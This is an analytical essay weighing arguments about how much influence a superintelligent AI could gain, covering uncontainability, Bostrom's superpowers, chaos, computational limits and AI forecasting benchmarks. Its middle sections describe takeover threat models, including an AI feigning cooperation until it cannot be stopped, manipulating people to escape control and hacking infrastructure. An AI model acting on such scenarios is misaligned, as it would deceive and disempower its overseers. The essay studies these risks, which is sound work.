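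An AI could read what people have written down, so it would not have to start where Alice did. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with one another, and so might be stronger competitors than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. But Bob's power also depends on his job, his bank account and his legal rights. An AI would have these only if people granted them or if it obtained them, or their equivalent, without permission. For example, being good at its work would not make an AI richer if its owners kept everything it earned.

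Grace also doubts that intelligence usually beats other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Grace disputes the obvious objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to be informative. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur and someone moving at random might be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points apart.

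The earnings figures show that intelligence alone is not enough to take control of a society whose members have roughly equal rights and the same technology. They are much weaker evidence about a system that can run thousands of copies of itself, which no human can do.

### Rich domains and unforeseen strategies

The argument's third claim is that it is hard to establish what a cleverer agent could not do. This claim does not depend on how people became powerful.

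Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, if we cannot search its possibilities thoroughly enough to find all the best strategies and what we know of its mechanics doesn't let us easily show that some event or goal is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe is not rich when treated purely as a set of rules, but real chess is, because the players are people in a room. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win includes annoying the opponent, offering them candy, drugging them, bribing the referees and moving a piece while nobody is looking.

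Even a computer program can find options that its designers overlooked. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an evolutionary algorithm used to design a clock circuit arranged the transistors into a radio. Yudkowsky concludes that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know.

In a rich domain, we may be unable to foresee all the strategies open to an agent, which Yudkowsky calls *cognitive uncontainability*. The usual reason is that the agent is smarter than us. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, the explanatory website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, illustrates this with the chess program Deep Blue. If you could predict its every move, you could play chess as well as it does. But the article notes that a program less competent than a person can also surprise us by searching among options that people find hard to think about, so an agent's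 unpredictability is not a measure of its power.

An agent has *strong* cognitive uncontainability when it knows facts that we don't and uses them to form strategies that we would not recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand a proposal to run cold river water over the surfaces inside. If they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. Arbital concludes that our century is strongly uncontainable from the standpoint of theirs.

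Yudkowsky gives two main arguments for expecting a superintelligence to be strongly uncontainable by us. The first is that some domains, especially human psychology, are complicated and have produced surprises before. The second is that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have found all the laws of the universe.

He also records arguments on the other side. We understand some domains well enough to set firm limits. For example, no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in a universe with so many stars, is also weak evidence of limits. If physics allowed something like faster-than-light travel, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived. And tic-tac-toe, played by the rules, shows that any agent can be contained in at least some domains.

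In the lead example, the laws of chemistry rule out only chemical methods. Particle accelerators can turn lead into gold, though only in minute amounts. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that a proof of safety may cover only the routes its author thought of.

However, the definition of a rich domain refers to what *we* can rule out. People in the 11th century could not rule out a perpetual motion machine, but no amount of intelligence would have produced one. Our inability to show that an outcome is impossible does not mean that a better mind could bring it about. Yudkowsky himself assigns at least a one-in-three chance of uncontainability to any superintelligence whose options go beyond reporting which mathematical statements are provable. That estimate gives engineers a reason to be careful, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that the AI could do nearly anything.

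In the air conditioner example, the later period's advantage came from several centuries of experiments, instruments and industry rather than from superior intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that people in both periods had the same kind of brain. To surprise us in the same way, an AI would have to learn facts that we have not discovered, which might require evidence it does not have.

### From cognitive abilities to power

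Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence *would* gain power needs to explain how. Bostrom's explanation is a list of six "superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8* summarises.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
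| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, taking over infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over the world |

An AI would not need to start with all six superpowers. One that was very good at AI research could use that ability to give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI improves itself until it has all six, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly once people can no longer stop it. It would need some way to affect the physical world, but Bostrom thinks a single willing human helper would probably be enough at first.

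An ability counts as a superpower here only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be better than any human hacker and still lack the hacking superpower, because the world's security engineers, with their own AI tools, might together be better. An AI with all six superpowers would by definition be in an extraordinarily strong position, so the list does not itself show that greater intelligence leads to such a position.

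We also cannot assume that an AI with one superpower would have the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence increases along a single line, and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman abilities in others. Bostrom also expects early AI systems to have uneven skills, but thinks that a system able to improve itself could fill the gaps. In its 2015 reply, MIRI leaves open whether an AI's other abilities would keep pace with its programming or "lag far behind".

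*The Problem* relies more on a comparison with games than on a list of abilities. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines will at some point make better moves than we do. MIRI adds that the real world is harder to defend than a chessboard, because people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and there would still be many more. An AI could also prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to succeed.

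Chess, however, gives both players the same pieces. A perfect player with only a king could at best draw. In a conflict with an AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, the factories and the armies, unless they had already handed these over. The AI's skill would matter a great deal, but so would its starting position, which the comparison leaves out.

The point about many attempts is stronger, but it depends on how the attempts are related. If an AI had a hundred independent plans, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. But if every plan required the AI to operate undetected for several months, and it had only a 10 percent chance of doing so, the overall chance of success could not exceed 10 percent, however many plans it had. A failed attempt might also alert people to the other plans.

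Carlsmith's more cautious version avoids several of these difficulties. He describes intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, and building agents much more intelligent than people as "playing with fire". The systems he is concerned with need only outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. His argument does not require an intelligence explosion or a single AI that dominates the world.

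Carlsmith also stresses that people have an advantage chimpanzees lacked, because they will control much of how they build AI and give it power, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 5 percent chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised this to more than 10 percent the following year. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. Both estimates also depend on what goals AI systems would have, so the gap between them doesn't only reflect disagreement about how much influence intelligence brings.

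### Replacing "intelligence" with whatever confers power

A defender of the argument can try to avoid the dispute over whether intelligence lets an agent dominate others. The defender can let sceptics choose any mental property P that they think does. Future AI systems might be superhuman at P, the defender argues, so the danger is the same.

This is a good answer to critics who object only to the word "intelligence". Even if charm and political judgement matter more than mathematical ability, AI systems could become better than people at those too. MIRI argued similarly in its reply to Davis, suggesting that "intelligence" is as good a term as any for the kind of power that does not depend on physical strength or on the details of an agent's surroundings. It also acknowledged that the link between intelligence and power becomes trivial if "intelligence" just means a kind of power.

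But changing the definition only changes which claim needs evidence. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and deliberately excludes "achieving objectives". We can test whether machines are getting better at these abilities, but we have to argue separately that the abilities bring power. If P is defined as whatever brings power, that argument is unnecessary. But then a machine's victories at Go no longer show that it is gaining P, because we do not know that skill at Go is part of P.

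There may also be no such mental property. A president's power comes largely from the office, and the same person has far less of it the day after leaving. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness among the things that help people gain power, and says there is no clear reason to think that an advantage in intelligence will eventually overcome disadvantages in all of these. One could define P as the ability to acquire such things, but how much P is enough would then depend on how willing others are to hand them over. An AI with enough P to take control of a careless company might achieve nothing in a careful one.

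The substitution therefore shows that AI could become dangerous without being "intelligent" in any particular sense, but it gives no reason to think that an AI with a great deal of P could bring about nearly any outcome.

### Sufficient influence is not unlimited influence

Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". MIRI answered that Bostrom had not claimed this. It argued that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited in important ways, and that an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the same sort of advantage over us.

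In this reply, *unlimited influence* means that an AI could bring about every outcome of practical interest, while *sufficient influence* means that it could bring about one particular outcome, such as taking control from humanity. People do not have unlimited influence over chimpanzees, because they could not teach them calculus, but this limit would not stop people from exterminating chimpanzees or putting all the survivors in zoos.

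Much of the argument about risk requires only that an AI have enough influence to win a conflict with humanity. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists the point that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics among the objections the book answers. The chapter's title, "We'd Lose", is a claim about who would win such a conflict. An AI could win without being able to predict next month's weather, cure every disease or persuade every person it spoke to.

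*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, assumes that a superintelligence could bring "any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". A catastrophe would not require this much control, since an AI that could release a deadly engineered virus might cause one while controlling very few of the Earth's resources.

The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the case for concern, but anyone who answers Davis this way gives up the claim that an AI's influence would be unbounded. They cannot then assume that an AI could talk any operator into anything, or that no safeguard could ever hold. Those are further claims about particular outcomes, and each needs its own support.

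Bostrom does describe how an actor with limited abilities could gain enormous influence. He imagines a "wise singleton", an actor that is patient, internally coordinated and free of opponents, and asks what abilities it would need to take over much of the accessible universe. He concludes that the threshold is low and that humanity's present abilities already exceed it. Given enough time, such an actor could develop whatever technology it lacked at the start. An AI with just enough influence to take control might therefore be able to expand that influence almost without limit.

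The wise singleton has no opponents by definition, so the thought experiment applies to an AI only after it has defeated or outlasted everyone who might resist, and cannot show that it would succeed in doing so. Even then, its influence would be bounded because, as Bostrom notes, the expansion of the universe puts most distant stars permanently out of reach.

The claim that an AI would have sufficient influence depends on how much is sufficient and how much the AI would have. Grace suggests that the range is wide. All AI systems together probably could not take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

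## Limits set by evidence, chaos and computation

An agent usually has to predict roughly what its actions will lead to in order to bring about a chosen outcome. Some limits on prediction apply to every mind, and greater intelligence can at most bring an agent closer to them. How much these limits restrict an agent's influence depends on how close people already are to them and on whether the agent needs the prediction at all.

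### What three frames of a falling apple can reveal

Yudkowsky's best-known claim about evidence comes from his parable *That Alien Message*. Stars around the galaxy begin to flicker in a pattern that gives Earth one bit per second. The first grid, of 4,194,304 bits, takes about a month and a half to arrive, and another follows every ten years. The people on Earth have an average IQ of 140 and spend the years between grids analysing the data. They work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth grid they can predict the next picture almost exactly.

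Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used the available evidence very poorly. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them correctly, would be considering general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky means only that the AI would have thought of the theory and taken it seriously, since it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher.

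The story also states the theoretical limit, which is that an agent cannot expect one more bit of evidence to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million therefore needs about 20 bits of relevant evidence to reach even odds. A webcam frame can contain millions of bits, so three frames would be plenty if the number of bits were the only limit.

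The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that hardly any of those bits have anything to do with gravity. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is no more informative than a toy one. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, including two apples in view of the camera. But for 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass, but correcting this does not change the conclusion.) On a webcam the apples would simply fall side by side, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls, an extremely sensitive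 balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction in the 1790s.

The same frames fit simpler theories. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall with Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10^25 times heavier than an apple lies out of view. General relativity is even harder to infer, because its differences from Newton's theory are so small that only careful astronomy has revealed them. Mercury's orbit drifts by an extra hundredth of a degree per century, and starlight that grazes the sun bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal disclosed that the post's apple and grass were computer graphics, made with software that included neither theory. An AI that cannot rule out being shown an animation has to consider any law of motion a programmer might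 have used.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky by suggesting that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with the mathematics of curved space. Newtonian gravity is much easier to simulate, but a theory can have short equations even when the program that solves them is long. However, relativity was a natural step for Einstein because he already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, which three pictures of an apple do not reveal.

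Other readers pointed out that the laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes, which is in principle more than enough data to identify the laws. But a hypothesis that explains the images must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and that description would be far longer than the laws. Incorrect laws might be preferred if they allow a shorter description of everything else.

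This dispute is partly about what counts as considering a hypothesis. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give general relativity a fairly high probability, which is more than the story claims. A mind that explored enough mathematics would eventually come across Einstein's equations, even without seeing an apple fall. One of titotal's rival explanations even points towards them, since Einstein began from the idea that nobody in a closed spaceship could distinguish steady acceleration from gravity. But an agent gains no influence just by listing a theory. To build something that relies on the theory, the agent must know that it is better than its rivals, and the frames do not contain that information. In the story, too, the people gain power over the senders only after they get onto the senders' internet, read their physics papers and place orders with their laboratories.

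A real AI would have far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledged. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test of the same ability, reported by The Free Press Journal in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). It asks whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists in 1911 already had special relativity, the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, precise evidence that different materials fall at the same rate, and the geometry of curved spaces. This was enough, since Einstein needed little else. A system that passed would have matched one of the greatest feats of human reasoning, perhaps in an hour instead of four years, but it would still have relied on evidence that took people centuries to collect.

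### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Good evidence and the right theory are not always enough to predict the future either. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could therefore calculate the entire future. In 2023 Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, answered that an agent with only approximate knowledge of the present may be unable to predict the future even approximately.

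Their argument concerns *chaotic* systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. A forecast of such a system is useful until the error exceeds whatever the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Multiplying the precision by a thousand again adds only another 20 days, so a millionfold improvement gains about 40 days, and an extra year would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

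Weather may be even harder to predict than this suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first thousandfold improvement added 20 days, and each further one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 40 days.

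Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate. Better instruments and computers can reduce the initial error but not eliminate it, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty at the scale of atoms. A chaotic system can amplify this uncertainty quickly. In Heninger and Johnson's pinball example, if each bounce multiplies an error by five, an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres in twelve bounces.

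An agent can often still predict averages. Past records show roughly how often it rains in Paris in July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson warn that this doesn't always work, because the statistics of some chaotic systems shift unpredictably, and others settle into one of several patterns depending on tiny differences in their starting conditions. They also describe chaotic behaviour in neurons and suggest that it might make people harder to manipulate.

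### Steering a system one cannot predict

The main reply to Heninger and Johnson is that an agent can often get what it wants without predicting far ahead. A good pinball player cannot foresee the next twelve bounces but can keep the ball within reach of the flippers. Likewise, people build roofs that will withstand most of next winter's storms without being able to forecast them.

Regular correction can keep an error small even when it would otherwise grow quickly. Suppose an error doubles at every step and an agent can measure it to within a millimetre. If the agent measures once and then does nothing, the error could exceed a kilometre after 20 steps. If the agent measures and corrects at every step, the error never grows beyond about two millimetres, even though the agent never predicts more than one step ahead.

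Physicists have done this with real chaotic systems. Such a system keeps passing close to regular, repeating motions that it cannot sustain. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a method in which the controller waits until the system nears one of these motions, then on every cycle measures how far off it is and gives it a slight push back. Later that year William Ditto and colleagues used small adjustments to a magnetic field to make a chaotically wobbling metal ribbon move regularly. NASA engineers had already exploited the same sensitivity to small pushes in the 1980s, when they used small amounts of leftover fuel to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet.

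Chaos can make a system easier to influence, since small pushes have large effects, but it also makes it harder to choose a push that will have the intended effect. Some people infer from the large effects that a superintelligence could direct the weather with pushes no bigger than the flap of a butterfly's wings. To choose a push that would divert a hurricane three weeks from now, however, the agent would need to forecast the hurricane's path with and without the push, and chaos rules out that kind of forecast. A push chosen at random would change the weather in three weeks, but it would be as likely to make things worse as better.

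To steer the system, the agent must also stay in continual contact with it, through sensors that report faster than errors grow and controls strong enough to correct them. It loses control soon after either fails. The ribbon was controlled with one magnetic field and a few measurements, but the atmosphere has an enormous number of growing disturbances, and nobody has controls for them. The 1990 method also stabilises only motions that the system already comes close to making, so it cannot produce arbitrary outcomes.

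In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general limit on how much observation can help:

ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(best without feedback) + I(X; C)

ΔH is the number of bits by which a controller reduces uncertainty about the system's final state. I(X; C) is the mutual information (a measure also used to define empowerment) between the system's initial state X and the controller's action C. Observation can therefore improve control by at most I(X; C) bits, the amount of information the controller gathers and uses.

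Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent wants it off. The agent's only control is a button that toggles the lamp. Pressing it without looking doesn't help, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. If the agent looks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp ends up off. If it instead relies on a sensor that is right only 89 percent of the time, it gains half a bit, and the lamp ends up off 89 percent of the time. However intelligent the agent is, it cannot do better with that sensor and button.

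If the agent had a separate "off" button, though, it could turn the lamp off without looking. The theorem limits only what observation adds, and some actions need little observation. A shortage of information therefore restricts delicate interventions, such as steering one country's politics towards a particular law, much more than crude ones, such as destroying a power station. An AI might still be able to do great harm even if it knew too little to get exactly what it wanted.

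### Problems too large to compute

An agent might also have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to work out what to do. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list. One standard method that always finds the answer takes roughly twice as long with each added city. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about ten more cities in the same time, so here too, multiplying the resource adds only a fixed amount to the result.

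Some critics of AI risk have argued that computational complexity would limit a superintelligence as it limits people, so it could not be much more powerful than they are. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in the essay *Complexity No Bar to AI* that results about computational complexity apply under conditions that real problems seldom meet. The theorems usually describe the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, while an agent faces particular cases of limited size. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, even though there were far too many possible routes to check one by one. An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. A delivery company loses little by taking a route 2 percent longer than the best one, and computers can find such routes quickly.

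Gwern also argues that an AI could use more computing power than people, run better algorithms and make many copies of itself. A small advantage on each task may have large consequences when agents compete. For example, a player with a 55 percent chance of winning each independent round has about a 99.9 percent chance of winning the majority of 1,000 rounds. Such an advantage would be consistent with complexity theory even if every problem remained hard.

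These points refute the argument that computational hardness must keep AI close to the human level. But they do not make every problem solvable, and sometimes an approximate answer is useless. A guess that gets 127 bits of a 128-bit encryption key right will usually still fail to decrypt the message. A machine making a billion billion guesses per second would need about ten trillion years to try every key. An intelligent attacker would instead look for a flaw in the cipher, break into a computer that stores the message unencrypted, or bribe someone who knows the key. The difficulty of finding the key by guessing protects the message only if none of these alternatives works.

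### Forecasting as a test

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses several of these limits to argue against Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom calls a system's resistance to improvement its *recalcitrance*. If recalcitrance stays constant while the effort the system can put into improving itself rises with its intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate, without an explosion.

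Benthall then asked how an agent could get better at prediction. It can update its beliefs more accurately until it does so perfectly, and calculate faster up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its initial assumptions without evidence. Only data have no upper limit, and the agent cannot get more by thinking, because it has to interact with whatever it wants to learn about.

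This is a good reason to doubt that a sealed computer could become an unlimited predictor by rewriting its own code. The argument is weaker for an AI with internet access, which can already reach vast amounts of data and may be able to rent more hardware. An upper limit on accuracy also leaves much room for improvement if present systems are far below it. No person comes close to updating perfectly on everything they have read, so a better reasoner might learn a lot from evidence that people already have.

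Forecasting tournaments are one way to measure how much room is left for better predictions. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They reasoned that chance causes what they call "irreducible error". Researchers commonly measure error with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event really has an 80 percent chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows this will score 0.16 on average.

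The newest direct comparison of professional and AI forecasters comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, when the tournament included 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

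The best bot scored higher than six of the ten professionals and lower than the other four. The essay *AI and Its Consequences* had given a 60 percent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform "most trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The individual rankings offer some support for this forecast, but the best of 274 bots probably owes part of its position to luck, and the team result shows no AI advantage.

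Other comparisons put the best AI systems level with top human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

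Dominus (2026) noted in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for each market question, so a system can do well by copying that price. As of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping prediction-market pages out of the models' search results. Eight recent models answered 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and could read only material published before that date. On the 54 questions that also had a market on Polymarket, a betting site, the leading systems matched the market, and three scored slightly better.

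Search improved the accuracy of all eight models, and those that read more pages per question tended to gain more. Models that forecast better without search did not clearly gain more or less from it. These results are what we would expect from Benthall's argument. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives a similar explanation for the recent progress. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Narayanan and Kapoor considered superhuman speed irrelevant to most tasks, but here it allows a forecaster to use evidence that people would not have time to read. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup in August, including first place, but compared such contests to exhibition matches.

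It is less clear how much further forecasters could improve. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested had only about 31 percent less squared error than a constant 50 percent forecast. Some of the remaining error was due to chance, but some came from avoidable mistakes, such as trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* compares geopolitics with sport, where prediction markets improve on a constant 50 percent forecast by only 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13 points, mostly on geopolitical questions, so geopolitics is evidently much more predictable than sport. According to the essay, further ordinary gains are possible, but dramatic ones should not be expected.

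There is also direct evidence that human crowds have not reached the limit. *When Do Language Models Add Value* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four older models without search on nearly 5,000 questions. The best model's error was about 25 percent higher than that of the existing forecasts, most of which came from markets and crowds, but adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones reduced the error by about 3 percent. If the existing forecasts had contained only irreducible error, no addition could have improved them. The models made smaller corrections where more people had taken part, which suggests that large crowds leave less room for models to improve the forecasts.

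Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with trained people at forecasting but has not clearly passed them, though their essay left open how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If irreducible error is what keeps AI from pulling ahead, the best systems should level off close to the best human teams. Two seasons of near-ties fit that expectation, but they would also fit AI that is on course to overtake people. Even if AI clearly wins, its margin might be small, because no forecaster can predict the part of an outcome that is due to chance.

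An agent that wants to influence events has to predict what would happen *if* it did one thing or another, which these tournaments don't measure. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions, but experts he consulted thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there are now using a strategy game similar to *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. An agent in the real world can't replay events like this, though it can often try something small and watch the result.

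### Which outcomes remain possible

These limits put some outcomes beyond any agent's reach. An agent could not reliably name the winning numbers of a fair lottery before the draw unless it could interfere with the draw. It could not restore a burnt letter if no copy or readable trace survived, or reliably predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. It could not read a message encrypted with a truly random key of the same length if the key was used only once and then destroyed, because every possible message of that length would fit the encrypted text equally well. The limits also rule out most plans that depend on a long chain of precise events with no chance to correct mistakes. For example, an AI that was cut off after sending one email could not count on a particular sequence of reactions over several months.

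If "any outcome of practical interest" includes these cases, the assumption of unbounded influence is false. But most outcomes that people hope for or fear from advanced AI do not depend on such predictions. An AI would not need to know which of its investments would succeed to earn a billion dollars, or know next year's weather to cause a famine. It could try several approaches, abandon those that failed and adjust the rest. When an agent can reach an outcome by many routes and correct its course along the way, the limits on prediction make success slower and less certain but do not rule it out.

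Limits on evidence give the people who build AI systems some control over how much influence those systems have. An AI that cannot observe the effects of its actions cannot correct them, and an AI that cannot run experiments must rely on evidence gathered by others. Developers can restrict both feedback and experiments, though doing so would make the system less useful. Even an AI free to observe and adjust would need time and materials for each attempt, and people or other machines might adjust their own actions to counter it.

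## Limits set by resources, time and rivals

An agent that can experiment and correct its mistakes still needs resources and time. Even with a correct plan for a bridge, for example, builders must test the ground, obtain permits, raise money, buy steel and wait for the concrete to harden before the bridge can open. A better engineer could shorten some of these steps, but she would still have to wait for the concrete. People who don't want the bridge can also go to court to try to stop it.

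### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use the term *marginal return* for the benefit of adding one more unit of something while everything else stays the same. If an air force has run out of planes, for example, another pilot adds nothing. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested thinking about intelligence in the same way. For any task, we can ask how much being smarter would help, how soon, and what else would then hold up the work.

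Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can do anything a person can do through a computer. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little, and he named five factors that would limit it.

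| Limiting factor | Example | What intelligence could do about it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and laboratory animals develop at their own pace | Replace some animal experiments with work on cells |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another move chaotically | Very little for chaotic systems, but better measuring tools could help in biology |
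| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for drug trials | Improve the trial system or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first. He thinks AI will eventually find ways around many of them, though never around physical laws. The human constraints also depend on the AI's goals. Amodei has in mind an AI that wants to respect laws and avoid harming people. An AI without those aims could skip a clinical trial, but it would still have to find out whether the drug worked, and breaking the law would give people a reason to stop it.

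Amodei guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that scientists could often have made these discoveries much earlier. For example, they had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing method, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. This suggests that good ideas were scarcer than experiments.

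He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both require progress at 100 times the normal rate or more. The difference is the delay before the first results. Suppose every new treatment needs four experiments in a row, each lasting six months. No treatment could then arrive in the first year, but thousands could arrive together after two years if enough laboratories worked in parallel. The AI would need the equipment and money to run all those laboratories, so its progress would be limited by resources as well as time.

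### When thinking is only part of the work

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 60 are thinking and 40 are experiments. If an AI does all the thinking instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so it is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of the time and the AI thinks k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

An AI that thinks ten times faster than people would finish this project in 46 days. One that thinks ten thousand times faster would still need 40 days and about nine minutes, because 40 days of the project don't depend on how fast the AI thinks.

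The formula assumes that the AI needs the same experiments as people do. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, challenges that assumption. It accepts that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results, but lists several ways to wait less. The AI might find the answer in old observations. It might replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones, or measure several things at once and think harder to work out what each result means. It could also build something that works whichever way the answer turns out, as engineers did by equipping GPS satellites to keep time both with and without Einstein's correction.

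Once thinking is instant, the speed-up depends entirely on how long the remaining experiments take, so these methods could make a large difference. If better planning cuts the experiments from 40 days to 20, the project becomes 5 times faster. If the 40 days consist of four independent ten-day tests, the AI can run them together and finish 10 times faster. To finish 1,000 times faster, though, it would have to fit all the experiments into less than two and a half hours.

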